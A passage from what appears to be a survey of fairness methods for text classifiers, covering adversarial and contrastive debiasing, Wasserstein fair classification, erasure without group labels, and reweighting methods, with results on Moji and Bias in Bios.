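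Yet the mixed layer still uses gender, so the classifier can repeat the earlier error and label a female surgeon as a nurse when a new text gives only weak evidence of her occupation.

The first part of the theorem assumes that the group features predict the group perfectly and also predict the task label on the examples nearest the boundary of the best clean classifier. Under these assumptions, some layer that depends on the group gives the classifier a larger margin than the clean layer does, while the adversary's accuracy stays the same. The second part also assumes that task label and group match on those nearest examples, and that the group features help the task there more than they help the adversary on its own hardest examples. The group-dependent layer then also has a lower combined loss, so training favors it even when λ is in the loss.

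The proof covers a fixed encoder with linear layers on top. To see whether the problem occurs without these restrictions, Kumar and colleagues trained RoBERTa classifiers with an adversary and compared their spuriousness scores with those of classifiers trained the ordinary way. They chose the λ that best removed the unwanted attribute. On the contradiction task, where the attribute was the presence of negation words, the adversary lowered the score at every level of skew but left it well above zero. On both tweet tasks it made no significant difference. On the artificial task, adversarial training made the classifier rely on sentence length, which it did not do at all under ordinary training.

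They then started from a contradiction classifier trained on data with no correlation between negation and label, so its spuriousness score was low. Adversarial training raised the score at every level of skew they tried. A developer who adds an adversary as a precaution could therefore make a fair classifier less fair.

These results are hard to reconcile with the smaller gaps that Han and colleagues measured on tweets. The two studies used different encoders, but the way they chose λ may matter more. Han and colleagues picked the adversarial model with the highest accuracy on development data, and the usual development set for Moji is balanced, so relying on dialect lowers accuracy there. Kumar and colleagues picked the setting that best hid the attribute, though their theorem gives little reason to trust that criterion.

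### Contrastive training

Contrastive training needs no adversary. It compares the vectors within a batch and moves some pairs together and others apart. Shen and colleagues start from a loss for a text i and a partner p:

−log [ exp(s_ip / τ) / Σ_q exp(s_iq / τ) ]

Here s is the similarity of two vectors, the sum runs over all other texts q in the batch, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The loss is small when i is closer to its partner than to the rest. A label term L_label averages this loss over partners with the same task label, and a group term L_group averages it over partners from the same group. The full objective is

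αL_task + β(L_label − L_group)

The minus sign means that texts from the same group should not cluster. Because both terms contain the same sum over the batch, that sum cancels, and the bracket reduces for each text to

(average similarity to the same group − average similarity to the same label) / τ

In Moji's skewed training set, 80% of AAE tweets are happy, and 80% of happy tweets are in AAE. For a happy AAE tweet, the other happy AAE tweets also cancel out of the difference. The remaining terms pull the tweet towards happy SAE tweets and push it away from sad AAE tweets, which directly discourages the encoder from using dialect as a clue to sentiment.

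The method reduced the GAP there from 0.402 to 0.139 and raised accuracy from 72.1% to 75.8%. A linear probe recovered dialect only 55.8% of the time. Training took 1.5 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 6.5 times for the three adversaries.

Mixing the groups across all texts is meant to make the encoder's representation Z independent of the group A, and so to achieve demographic parity, which lowers accuracy when base rates differ between groups. Chi, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Supervised Contrastive Learning for Fair Text Classification*, instead try to make Z independent of A among texts with the same label Y, and so to achieve equalised odds. They measure the remaining dependence by the conditional mutual information I(Z; A | Y), which is zero when this independence holds.

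To lower it, they make an altered copy Z′ of each text's vector, for example by translating the text into another language and back. If the copy and the label together nearly determine the original vector, then

I(Z; A | Y) ≈ I(Z′; Z | Y) − I(Z′; Z | A, Y)

Each term on the right corresponds to a contrastive loss. Minimising the first draws texts with the same label together, so nurses move closer to other nurses. Maximising the second keeps each text close to its own copy and pushes it away from other texts with the same label and group. Female nurses therefore move apart from one another but stay near nurses in general, so they are mixed with male nurses.

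On Bias in Bios and a set of toxic comments, Chi and colleagues report a better trade-off between task performance and equalised odds than earlier methods achieved. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) adds a theoretical argument for conditioning on the label, since its method achieves equalised odds without changing the demographic parity gap. However, Shen and colleagues found in a 2022 comparison that within-label mixing barely improved fairness on Bias in Bios.

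### Why 28 labels are harder than two

On Bias in Bios, overall mixing lowered linear leakage from 99.2% to 75.2% but left the GAP at 0.168. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the large number of labels, which makes it harder for training to give each label its own region, so texts with the same label end up scattered.

They tested this by keeping only nurses and surgeons. Ordinary training gave a GAP of 0.167 and 96.6% accuracy. INLP reduced the GAP to 0.158, three adversaries to 0.104, and contrastive training to 0.049, with accuracy down to 94.6%. A probe still recovered gender 85.6% of the time after contrastive training, but this doesn't mean the training failed, because predicting gender from the true occupation alone would be right about 88% of the time.

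The simplified loss may also help explain the difference. The table shows how strongly this loss pulls a text about a female nurse towards other texts (positive numbers) or pushes it away from them (negative numbers), in a batch with the same mix as the training set.

| Other texts | Nurses and surgeons only | All 28 occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | +0.01 | +0.81 |
| Male nurses | +0.09 | +0.09 |
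| Women in other occupations | −0.10 | −0.91 |
| Men in other occupations | 0 | 0 |

With two occupations, the loss pulls a female nurse almost entirely towards male nurses. With 28, few women are nurses, so the pull towards other female nurses no longer cancels out and becomes the strongest. The loss then acts mostly like an ordinary task loss. The imbalance is greatest in occupations dominated by one gender, where gaps tend to be large.

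### Keeping the task information while removing the group

Penalising group information says nothing about which task information should survive. Zhou, Ip and Huang (2025), in *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning*, state both goals explicitly. A representation R is sufficient if the original text adds nothing to what R reveals about the label, and fair if R is independent of the group. Their method, FSRL, minimises

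−αV(R, Y) + (1 − α)V(R, A) + λD(R)

V is distance covariance, which measures whether texts that are far apart in R also tend to differ in label or group. Like HSIC, it detects nonlinear dependence and is zero only when the variables are independent. D keeps the vectors close to a standard normal distribution, which fixes their scale. A higher α gives the task more weight relative to fairness.

Zhou and colleagues prove that both goals are compatible if label and group are independent. Otherwise, some information is about both label and group, and α determines how much of it the encoder keeps. However, *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) proves that when test data match the training data, as in Bias in Bios, fair representation learning harms performance if it removes group information that ordinary training would have stored.

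Zhou and colleagues deleted gendered words from Bias in Bios, took vectors from a frozen BERT and applied FSRL with α = 0.5. SUP in the table is a projection method that subtracts information about the group.

| Method | Occupation accuracy | GAP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.1% | 0.163 |
| SUP | 79.3% | 0.157 |
| FSRL | 80.4% | 0.127 |
| INLP | 74.3% | 0.079 |
| Several adversaries | 60.2% | 0.061 |

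FSRL beats SUP on both measures, but INLP has a much smaller gap and loses six more points of accuracy. FSRL optimises demographic parity, while the table reports GAP, which measures equal opportunity. Zhou and colleagues leave independence within labels to future work. FairBatch did better than FSRL on both measures in the 2022 comparison by Shen and colleagues, although the texts were prepared differently.

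*KINDER* replaces the penalty with a projection inside the network, which developers can train together with the encoder. It applies many random cosine functions to the vectors, keeps a running average of the results for each group, and removes the directions in which these averages differ. Success is therefore not defined as one adversary's failure to identify the group. The basic version equalises only the averages, so the spread of the transformed vectors can still reveal the group. Further versions also match covariances and higher moments, but the guarantee covers only the statistics the developer chooses to match.

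### Adding noise to the group's part of the vector

In *FairNVT*, Tang, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) try to separate task information from group information and then obscure the group information with noise. They attach two small trainable modules, called adapters, to a frozen encoder. One produces a task vector and the other a group vector. An extra loss penalises similarity between the two vectors, as well as dependence between the task vector and the group, measured with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). The method then limits the length of the group vector, adds random Gaussian noise to it and joins it to the task vector for the final classifier. A further loss penalises differences between groups in the average predicted probability of each label, so the method optimises demographic parity.

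On Bias in Bios, FairNVT had an accuracy of 80.6% and a demographic parity difference of 1.6 points. The corresponding figures were 72.8% and 2.0 for standard BERT, 76.4% and 1.7 for INLP, and 82.4% and 1.9 for ConGater, another method based on adapters. FairNVT's gain in fairness over INLP is within the variation between runs. Standard BERT is also a weak baseline here, since ordinary classifiers in other studies of the dataset reach 80% accuracy or more. Tang and colleagues report no GAP for these models, so their result can't be compared with FSRL's.

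Their experiments on face photographs separate the effects of hiding the group and of fairness. The task was to recognise a smile, and the groups were women and men. Each row below shows a single run.

| Version | Task accuracy | Leakage | Parity gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither noise nor extra losses | 93.1% | 98.9% | 14.1 | 3.8 |
| Noise only | 93.0% | 54.2% | 14.8 | 4.8 |
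| Parity loss only | 92.7% | 98.9% | 8.6 | 4.4 |
| Full method | 93.1% | 52.1% | 9.1 | 2.5 |

Noise reduced leakage almost to chance but did not make the predictions fairer. The parity loss narrowed the parity gap, but gender remained almost perfectly recoverable.

Even the low leakage is doubtful. The joined vector contains the task vector unchanged, and a probe given only the task vector recovered gender 68.3% of the time. A good probe on the joined vector could do at least as well by ignoring the noisy entries, so the 52.1% must reflect the probe's difficulty in finding the signal among the noise. Probes with ten hidden layers did not overcome this difficulty. Averaging 50 noisy versions of the same group vector, obtained by repeated encoding, shrinks the noise by a factor of about seven and raised leakage from the joined vector to 92.5%.

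## Training for independence when group labels are missing

Most of the methods described so far need texts labelled by group. Concept erasure uses the labels to find what to remove, adversarial training uses them to train the adversary, and Gate also needs one for every new person it classifies. These labels are often unavailable. *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2023) gives the usual reasons: the organisation kept no record, the law restricts collecting the information, or people prefer not to give it.

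*What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), an interview study with practitioners, notes that the fairness methods in six open toolkits, including Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, all require demographic data. *Awareness in Practice* (2019) reports that legal requirements and company practice vary greatly between fields, and warns that methods for reducing bias might never be used in practice if companies cannot or will not collect or infer such data.

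A developer without group labels cannot calculate the GAP either, so an unfair classifier may go unnoticed.

### Two predictors and a critic

Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Text Classification with Wasserstein Independence*, replace the missing labels with a network's guesses. Their method is called Wasserstein fair classification (WFC), and Leteno and colleagues extended its theory and experiments in 2025. It places three small networks on top of a frozen encoder:

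- The group predictor, which the researchers call the "demonic" model, learns to predict the group from the encoder's vector. They train it first and then freeze it. Its hidden vector for a text is Z_a.
- The task classifier predicts the label. Its hidden vector, Z_y, is the representation that should become independent of the group.
- The critic estimates how strongly Z_y and Z_a depend on each other.

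The task classifier minimises

L_task + β × W₁(p(Z_y, Z_a), p(Z_y)p(Z_a))

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the joint distribution p(Z_y, Z_a), where both vectors come from the same text, and the product of the marginals p(Z_y)p(Z_a), where they come from texts picked independently at random. If the two distributions are identical, knowing a text's Z_a doesn't help predict its Z_y. The weight β sets how much this independence counts in training.

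The idea comes from adversarial training, but here the group predictor never changes. Only the critic has to keep up with the classifier.

### The Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance is also called the earth mover's distance. If one distribution is heaps of earth and the other is holes, the distance is the least work needed to fill the holes, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it travels.

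Suppose a classifier predicts the true sentiment of every tweet in Moji's skewed training set. The table compares how often each pair of prediction and dialect occurs with how often it would occur if the two were independent.

| Prediction and dialect | Joint distribution | Product of marginals | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy, AAE | 40% | 25% | +15 |
| Happy, SAE | 10% | 25% | −15 |
| Sad, AAE | 10% | 25% | −15 |
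| Sad, SAE | 40% | 25% | +15 |

The optimal transport plan moves 15% of the tweets from "happy, AAE" to "happy, SAE" and another 15% from "sad, SAE" to "sad, AAE". Each category is written as (1, 0) or (0, 1), so changing a tweet's dialect moves it a distance of √2. The Wasserstein distance is therefore 0.30 × √2 ≈ 0.42.

Mutual information also measures dependence, but Leteno and colleagues avoid it because the number of samples needed for a reliable estimate can grow exponentially with the mutual information, and because small changes in the data can alter the estimate.

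WFC does not search for the cheapest plan during training. It relies on an equivalent definition, in which the distance is the largest difference in average score that a function can produce between the two distributions, provided that its slope never exceeds 1. The critic learns such a function:

1. For a batch of texts, join each text's Z_y to its own Z_a. Then shuffle the Z_a vectors and join them again, which gives mismatched pairs.
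2. Adjust the critic so that matched pairs score higher on average than mismatched ones. Clamp its weights between −0.01 and 0.01 to limit the slope.
3. After several batches, hold the critic fixed and adjust the task classifier to reduce its task loss plus β times the difference in average scores.

Clamping limits the critic's slope, but the limit isn't exactly 1, so the critic estimates a multiple of the distance. Newer ways of limiting the slope gave worse results.

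### What the theory guarantees

Write I_W(Ŷ, A) for the Wasserstein distance between the joint distribution of prediction and group and the product of their marginals. The first lemma ties it to demographic parity:

I_W(Ŷ, A) = (√2/2) × Σ_a P(A = a) × Σ_y |P(Ŷ = y | A = a) − P(Ŷ = y)|

In the Moji example every difference is 0.3, and the formula again gives 0.42. The measure is zero only when demographic parity holds.

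The lemma has a second part for equal opportunity. Among texts with true label y, the distance between correctness and group is

√2 × Σ_a P(A = a | Y = y) × |TPR of group a − overall TPR|

The weights in the Wasserstein measure make a gap count for less when one group is small. De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female ones. About 15% of the surgeons are women, so the measure is 0.06. It would be 0.12 for the same gap if half the surgeons were women. GAP ignores group sizes, so reducing the Wasserstein measure does not always reduce GAP by a similar amount.

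WFC has only the predicted group Â, not the true group A. The second lemma adds the group predictor's error rate:

I_W(Ŷ, A) ≤ I_W(Ŷ, Â) + 2√2 × P(Â ≠ A)

For two groups of equal size, predictions independent of the predicted group could still have a demographic parity gap of up to four times the group predictor's error rate. The group predictor is right about 99% of the time on Bias in Bios, so the bound is about 4 percentage points. On Moji it is right 88.5% of the time, so the bound is 46 points.

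The training penalty applies to hidden vectors, not predictions, so a further theorem is needed to connect the two. It shows that reducing the dependence between Z_y and Z_a also limits the dependence between Ŷ and Â, but the limit includes an extra term for texts on which either network lacks confidence. With 28 occupations, this term is about 38 times the share of such texts. The measure of dependence between Ŷ and Â cannot exceed about 0.71 for two equal groups, so the theorem guarantees nothing if 2% or more of the texts fall below the chosen confidence margin. A developer can choose a smaller margin, but then the other term in the limit grows. The theory gives a reason to expect that reducing the distance will help, but it does not prove that any trained classifier is fair.

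### What "no sensitive labels" means

Leteno and colleagues say that WFC needs no annotations of sensitive attributes in the training data. The classifier needs no group labels in training or in use, but the group predictor has to learn from texts that have them. In the main experiment on Bias in Bios, the predictor learns from 1% of the training set, about 2,600 biographies. In other experiments, it learns from a different dataset with gender labels.

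This small number of labels is enough because the biographies still contain pronouns, which make gender easy to recognise. Dialect is harder to recognise, as the lower accuracy on Moji shows.

Choosing the settings also requires group labels. The researchers chose β, the learning rates and the hidden layer by the distance to optimum (DTO) on development data, which includes the fairness score. The development set of Bias in Bios has 40,000 biographies, about sixteen times as many as the group predictor was trained on. A developer with only the labeled 1% could calculate a fairness score from that 1%, but it would be far less precise, especially for small occupations.

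### Results on Moji and Bias in Bios

The table shows averages over five runs. The adversarial method and Gate use true group labels throughout training. The versions shown here keep the encoder frozen, as WFC does. DAFair, by Iskander and colleagues, is also designed for data without demographic information.

| Method | Moji accuracy | Moji fairness | Bios accuracy | Bios fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
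| Ordinary training | 72.3 | 61.2 | 82.3 | 85.1 |
| WFC | 75.2 | 91.4 | 82.4 | 89.0 |
| WFC, equal opportunity version | 75.1 | 91.0 | 82.1 | 89.0 |
| DAFair | 79.5 | 73.1 | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| Adversarial training | 74.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 | 87.3 |
| Gate with balanced training | 74.9 | 86.2 | 79.4 | 90.8 |

On Moji, WFC raised the fairness score from 61.2 to 91.4, the highest of the methods compared, and accuracy by about three points. As with the earlier methods, the gain in accuracy depends on the test set being balanced. If errors are symmetrical between the two sentiments, WFC would classify about 78% of tweets correctly on data with the training set's skew, compared with 84% for ordinary training.

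On Bias in Bios, WFC raised fairness by 3.9 points and left accuracy unchanged. Gate was fairer but lost about three points of accuracy. The versions of Gate and adversarial training that also fine-tuned BERT both scored above 90 for fairness, and the fine-tuned Gate was also more accurate than WFC. WFC therefore came close to the best results on this dataset with far fewer group labels in training.

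The equal opportunity version applies the penalty only to texts that the classifier labels correctly. It did no better than the main version, even though the fairness score measures equal opportunity and the main version aims at demographic parity. The two aims conflict on biographies at full independence, but the penalty fell far short of that.

### Fairer predictions from a vector that still reveals the group

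WFC hardly reduced leakage. A probe recovered dialect from its vectors 86.9% of the time, compared with 87.9% after ordinary training, and gender 96.5% of the time, compared with 98.0%. Although WFC was designed to make the representation independent of the group, it made the predictions fairer while leaving the group almost as easy to recover.

A possible explanation is that the penalty weakens the group signal without removing it, since the Wasserstein distance depends on the scale of the vectors. Suppose one entry of Z_y is 1 for women and −1 for men, and the penalty shrinks these values to 0.1 and −0.1. The distance falls by a factor of ten, but a probe can multiply the entry by ten and recover everyone's gender. The classification layer may not do the same if that would do little to reduce the task loss.

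Leteno and colleagues then varied β. The table gives their results for Bias in Bios.

| β | Accuracy | Fairness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.8 | 87.2 | 98.1% |
| 1 | 82.4 | 89.0 | 96.7% |
| 5 | 81.8 | 88.9 | 91.8% |
| 10 | 81.6 | 88.6 | 86.1% |
| 100 | 81.2 | 87.9 | 77.7% |

Raising β from 1 to 100 cut leakage by 19 points, but fairness fell slightly and accuracy fell by more than a point. This is better evidence than a comparison between methods, because only the strength of one penalty changes. The exact leakage figures are less certain, since leakage at β = 5 was 87.4% in the 2023 experiments instead of 91.8%.

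On Moji, by contrast, fairness rose from 91.4 to 94.7 between β = 1 and β = 100, but accuracy fell from 75.2% to 67.9%. Leakage never dropped below 81%, and it was higher at β = 100 than at β = 5.

Where the penalty is applied matters more than one would expect from the theory. The researchers tried applying it to the classifier's first hidden layer and to the output scores, and also tried replacing the group predictor's hidden vector with just its prediction.

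| Penalty on Moji | Accuracy | Fairness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden vectors (standard) | 75.2 | 91.4 | 86.9% |
| First hidden vectors | 74.3 | 80.8 | 85.6% |
| Output scores | 73.5 | 70.2 | 64.5% |
| Last hidden vector and predicted group | 72.2 | 65.0 | 81.0% |

Penalising the output scores hid dialect best but left the classifier much less fair than the standard version. Using the predicted group was barely fairer than ordinary training, even though the second lemma is about that quantity. One possible reason is that a hidden vector can encode how strongly a tweet resembles each dialect, while the predicted group gives only the dialect assigned to it. On Bias in Bios, where gender is usually obvious, using the predicted group lowered fairness only from 89.0 to 87.5.

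### Learning the group from another dataset

To test WFC without gender labels from Bias in Bios, the researchers trained one group predictor on each of two collections of artificial text. EEC contains 8,640 template sentences written to test sentiment analysis, and Marked Personas contains 2,700 generated descriptions of people. The predictors correctly predicted gender in the biographies 98.1% and 98.4% of the time. With either predictor, WFC reached a fairness score of 88.9, almost the same as with labels from the biographies.

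The researchers then made the task harder by deleting words such as "she", "father" and "queen" from Marked Personas. The predictor's accuracy on the biographies fell to 75.3% on average and varied widely between runs. To improve it, they used domain adaptation, which trains a model on one kind of data so that it works on another. Training minimises the group predictor's error on the labelled source texts plus η times the Wasserstein distance between its hidden vectors for the source texts and for the biographies. This step doesn't require labels for the biographies.

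| Training of the group predictor | Its accuracy on Bios | WFC accuracy | WFC fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 75.3% | 82.5 | 86.8 |
| η = 0.5 | 96.5% | 82.5 | 87.4 |
| η = 1 | 98.0% | 82.4 | 88.7 |
| η = 2 | 95.9% | 82.5 | 87.2 |

Adaptation restored nearly all the lost fairness at η = 1. Fairness rose only 0.6 points as the predictor's accuracy rose from 75.3% to 96.5%, but it rose another 1.3 points with the last 1.5 points of accuracy. The quality of the hidden vector may therefore matter in ways that the predictor's accuracy doesn't capture. The published accuracies are also the best that each predictor reached on the biographies, and a developer without gender labels could not tell when a predictor had reached its best.

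The theory adds two terms for transfer, one for how much the two kinds of text differ and one for how well any single predictor could perform on both. It also assumes that the same text indicates the same group in both datasets. This is reasonable for "she", but a spelling typical of one dialect in 2013 may be common everywhere a decade later. Leteno and colleagues acknowledge that poor transfer could in theory make a classifier less fair. They did not test transfer on Moji because they had no other dataset with the same dialect labels.

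### Vectors from a larger language model

The researchers also repeated the experiment on Bias in Bios with SFR-Embedding-2_R, an embedding model built on the language model Mistral-7B. In July 2024, SFR-Embedding-2_R ranked first on MTEB, a benchmark for text embeddings.

| Method | Accuracy | Fairness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5 | 86.1 | 97.9% |
| WFC | 85.2 | 90.0 | 97.8% |
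| Adversarial training | 84.8 | 90.3 | 89.1% |
| Adversarial, balanced training | 84.3 | 91.4 | 86.2% |
| Gate, ordinary training | 85.3 | 83.5 | 100.0% |
| Gate, balanced training | 84.4 | 92.7 | 99.9% |

After ordinary training, the larger encoder was about three points more accurate than BERT but only one point fairer. WFC improved fairness by a further 3.9 points, the same gain as with BERT, and lost 0.3 points of accuracy. Gate with balanced training was clearly fairer than WFC, at 92.7, as was the adversarial method with balanced training. Adversarial training alone was fairer than WFC by less than the variation between runs. These three methods lost between 0.7 and 1.2 points of accuracy and used the true gender of every training subject. Where such labels exist, the results favour Gate with balanced training for anyone who puts fairness first. WFC is more attractive where they are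 missing, or where even one point of accuracy matters.

### Erasure guided by self-descriptions

WFC still needs some source of group labels. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* introduced H-SAL in June 2026, which instead uses what people write about themselves. Its data come from Stack Exchange, and the task is to predict whether readers found an answer helpful. Between 89% and 92% of the candidate users had written a usable profile, which might mention a job, a university or a native language.

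An encoder turns each answer into a vector x and its author's profile into a vector h. H-SAL calculates the covariance between each entry of x and each entry of h, finds the k directions in x that covary most strongly with the profiles, and removes them. SAL, the older method it builds on, does the same with group labels in place of h. Because a profile reflects many characteristics, a single erasure can remove information about several of them.

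The method works only if the profiles and the answers share the relevant group signal. Let a be the correlation between one feature of the answer and one feature of the profile, and b the correlation between that profile feature and the group. If all the correlations are non-negative, the answer's correlation with the group is at least

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

or zero if this is negative. With a and b both at 0.9, the minimum is 0.62. With both at 0.7, the formula guarantees nothing, so a moderately informative profile may point to the wrong directions.

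The table shows averages over three language models. The gap, in percentage points, combines differences in true positive rate for helpful and unhelpful answers. SAL removed two or five directions, depending on the attribute, and H-SAL removed 50.

| Attribute and community | Gap before | SAL | H-SAL | Accuracy before | SAL | H-SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display name, Stack Overflow | 4.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 69.2 | 68.4 | 67.5 |
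| Country, Stack Overflow | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 67.4 | 66.8 | 65.1 |
| Country, Mathematics | 9.7 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 61.0 | 60.9 | 57.1 |
| Reputation, Mathematics | 11.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 64.0 | 62.7 | 62.1 |
| Engagement, English | 9.6 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 63.6 | 62.2 | 61.7 |
| Gender, Stack Overflow | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 56.7 | 56.1 | 54.3 |

H-SAL often narrowed the gap as much as SAL or more, without using any group labels. Removing 50 random directions changed the gaps much less, so the profiles do identify relevant directions. But H-SAL also lowered accuracy, from 61.0% to 57.1% in Mathematics. Guessing is right half the time on this task, so the classifier lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

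H-SAL reduces gaps more than SAL partly because it removes more directions. When it removed only five, the country gap in Mathematics was 8.4, worse than SAL's 7.1, and the reputation gap on Stack Overflow was 2.1, compared with 0.2. When both methods removed 50, SAL's gap for display names on SuperUser fell from 4.4 to 2.7, slightly below H-SAL's 2.9. The researchers chose 50 because it reduced the gaps most, but they needed group labels to measure those gaps. They suggest that a developer without labels could look for a sharp drop in the strength of the covariances or set a limit on lost accuracy.

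The results for gender are inconclusive. The researchers inferred gender from display names, and only 376 answers in the SuperUser test set have a gender label. H-SAL narrowed the gap on that set from 11.6 to 10.4, but the gap varies by about 4.5 points when the answers are resampled.

WFC needs examples labelled by group, but the only information it needs about the authors is their text. H-SAL can be trained without group labels if the authors have described themselves, so it can't be used for anonymous posts.

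### When the inferred group is wrong

Kenfack and colleagues measured how much worse results get when group labels are guessed. They used tabular and image data rather than text, and only 20% of the examples had group labels. The table shows results for the Adult income data and the COMPAS reoffending data. The group predictor was right 85% of the time on Adult and 72% on COMPAS.

| Data and group labels used | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
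|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, no fairness method | 85.1% | 0.171 | 0.088 |
| Adult, true labels | 82.9% | 0.005 | 0.021 |
| Adult, inferred labels | 82.9% | 0.009 | 0.024 |
| Adult, confident inferences only | 83.0% | 0.007 | 0.015 |
| COMPAS, no fairness method | 68.1% | 0.285 | 0.325 |
| COMPAS, true labels | 63.4% | 0.032 | 0.039 |
| COMPAS, inferred labels | 63.4% | 0.049 | 0.099 |
| COMPAS, confident inferences only | 67.6% | 0.085 | 0.067 |

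Inferred labels worked almost as well as true ones on Adult. On COMPAS, where the predictor made more mistakes, inferred labels gave the same accuracy as true labels but an equal opportunity gap 2.5 times as large.

Kenfack and colleagues therefore train only on people whose group the predictor infers with confidence. They argue that a classifier can hardly discriminate against people whose group is difficult to detect. On COMPAS, this method recovered most of the lost accuracy and narrowed the equal opportunity gap, but the parity gap grew from 0.049 to 0.085. With text, the confident cases would also be unrepresentative, because they would be the AAE speakers whose tweets differ most from SAE. Training would ignore speakers who mix AAE and SAE.

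Inferred labels are even riskier for measuring fairness. Kenfack and colleagues cite a finding that a more accurate group predictor does not necessarily give a more accurate estimate of bias. To see why, suppose a classifier recognises 80 of 100 male surgeons and 60 of 100 female surgeons, a gap of 20 points. A group predictor labels all the men correctly but mistakes 20 of the women for men, so it is right for 90% of the surgeons.

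| Women mistaken for men | Measured rate, men | Measured rate, women | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 whom the classifier recognised | 83% | 50% | 33 points |
| 20 whom the classifier missed | 67% | 75% | −8 points |

In the second case, the auditor would conclude that the classifier favours women. Such errors are plausible because the same stereotyped words can influence both predictions. To detect the problem, the auditor needs at least a small sample of people whose task label and group are both known.

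People may also object to having their group guessed, even if the guess is accurate. Leteno and colleagues call WFC "highly compatible" with recent regulations because it needs few labels, but they give no legal analysis, and a person who declined to state their ethnicity may object just as much to a network that deduces it. Although WFC keeps only the task classifier after training, its developer will have built a tool that recognises gender in 99% of biographies and could use it for other purposes. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* similarly warns that methods that find signals of identity in order to remove them could also help someone profile users.

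## Correcting the training data or the predictions instead

A developer can also leave group information in the representation and instead correct the skew in the training data that leads the classifier to misuse it, or correct the classifier's predictions. Neither approach has to erase task information along with group information, but most of these methods still need group labels at some stage.

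| Method | Needed for training or adjustment | Needed for each new text |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced training | Group label for every training text | Text |
| FairBatch | Group label for every training text | Text |
| Equal-opportunity loss | Group label for every training text | Text |
| Gated model | Group label for every training text | Text and group |
| Thresholds by group | Scores, groups and true labels for a sample | Text and group |
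| Swapping identity words | List of identity words | Text |
| Fairness instruction in a prompt | Nothing | Text |

### Balanced training

Balanced training gives common and rare combinations of label and group equal influence. *Balancing out Bias* multiplies the loss on each text with label y and group a by

n_y / (2 × n_ya)

Here n_y is the number of training texts with that label, n_ya is the number that also belong to the group, and 2 is the number of groups. In Moji, the weights are as follows.

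| Combination | Share of training set | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy, AAE | 40% | 50 / (2 × 40) = 0.625 | 25% |
| Happy, SAE | 10% | 50 / (2 × 10) = 2.5 | 25% |
| Sad, AAE | 10% | 2.5 | 25% |
| Sad, SAE | 40% | 0.625 | 25% |

After weighting, guessing a tweet's sentiment from its dialect is no better than flipping a coin, so dialect alone no longer lowers the loss.

Down-sampling reaches the same balance by discarding texts. It would keep 10,000 tweets from each combination and drop the other 60,000.

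With 28 occupations, it matters what a developer balances. *Balancing out Bias* compared three choices on Bias in Bios.

| What is balanced | Method | Training texts | Accuracy | GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 257,000 | 82.3% | 0.160 |
| Gender overall | Down-sampling | 237,000 | 82.1% | 0.159 |
| Gender within each occupation | Down-sampling | 37,000 | 79.4% | 0.097 |
| Gender within each occupation | Weights | 257,000 | 75.7% | 0.139 |
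| Gender and occupation jointly | Down-sampling | 5,000 | 66.1% | 0.109 |
| Gender and occupation jointly | Weights | 257,000 | 74.7% | 0.074 |

Balancing gender overall changes almost nothing, because the skew lies within occupations. Balancing occupation and gender together cuts every combination to the size of the smallest, the 88 texts about female rappers, which leaves only about 5,000 texts across the 56 combinations. Weighting keeps all the texts, but one text about a female rapper then counts as much as 393 about female professors, which helps explain the lost accuracy.

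### Adjusting the balance during training

Fixed weights depend only on how many texts each combination has, not on how hard those texts are to classify. *FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) instead adjusts the mix of texts based on the classifier's current errors.

For equal opportunity on happy tweets in Moji, training would start with batches that contain 40% happy AAE and 10% happy SAE tweets. After each pass through the data, the program compares the error rates of these two groups. If happy SAE tweets have the higher rate, it increases their share of the batch by a fixed step and reduces the share of happy AAE tweets by the same amount, for example to 11% and 39%. If happy AAE tweets have the higher rate, it does the opposite.

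Roh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the loss, this procedure gets within one step of the best mix when there is a single gap. Bias in Bios has 28 gaps, one for each occupation. With several gaps, FairBatch adjusts the mix for only the widest one at each update, and the guarantee does not apply.

The FairBatch experiments used tabular data and images. On the Adult income data, a standard method with fixed weights reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.125 to 0.052 but raised the equal opportunity gap from 0.054 to 0.134. FairBatch, when set to equal opportunity, reduced the equal opportunity gap to 0.011 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. A developer who balances the data therefore still has to choose which fairness criterion to balance it for.

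### Losses that compare the groups

Shen and colleagues, in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, add the gap to the training loss:

L_task + λ × Σ |L_ya − L_y|

L_ya is the average loss on texts with label y and group a, and L_y is the average loss on all texts with label y. The sum runs over every combination of label and group.

With two groups, the penalty amounts to changing the weights during training. Happy SAE tweets have a weight of 0.1 in the ordinary loss, and happy AAE tweets have 0.4. While the SAE tweets have the higher loss, the penalty changes these weights to 0.1 + λ and 0.4 − λ. Setting λ to 0.15 gives both a weight of 0.25, as in balanced training. If λ exceeds 0.4, the weight on happy AAE tweets becomes negative, and training makes the classifier worse at recognising them, which is a form of levelling down.

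Shen and colleagues tested the two halves of this adjustment separately on Bias in Bios. When they only raised the weight of the worse-served group, GAP fell from 0.167 to 0.090, with 80.0% accuracy. When they only lowered the weight of the better-served group, GAP rose to 0.192 and accuracy fell to 76.7%.

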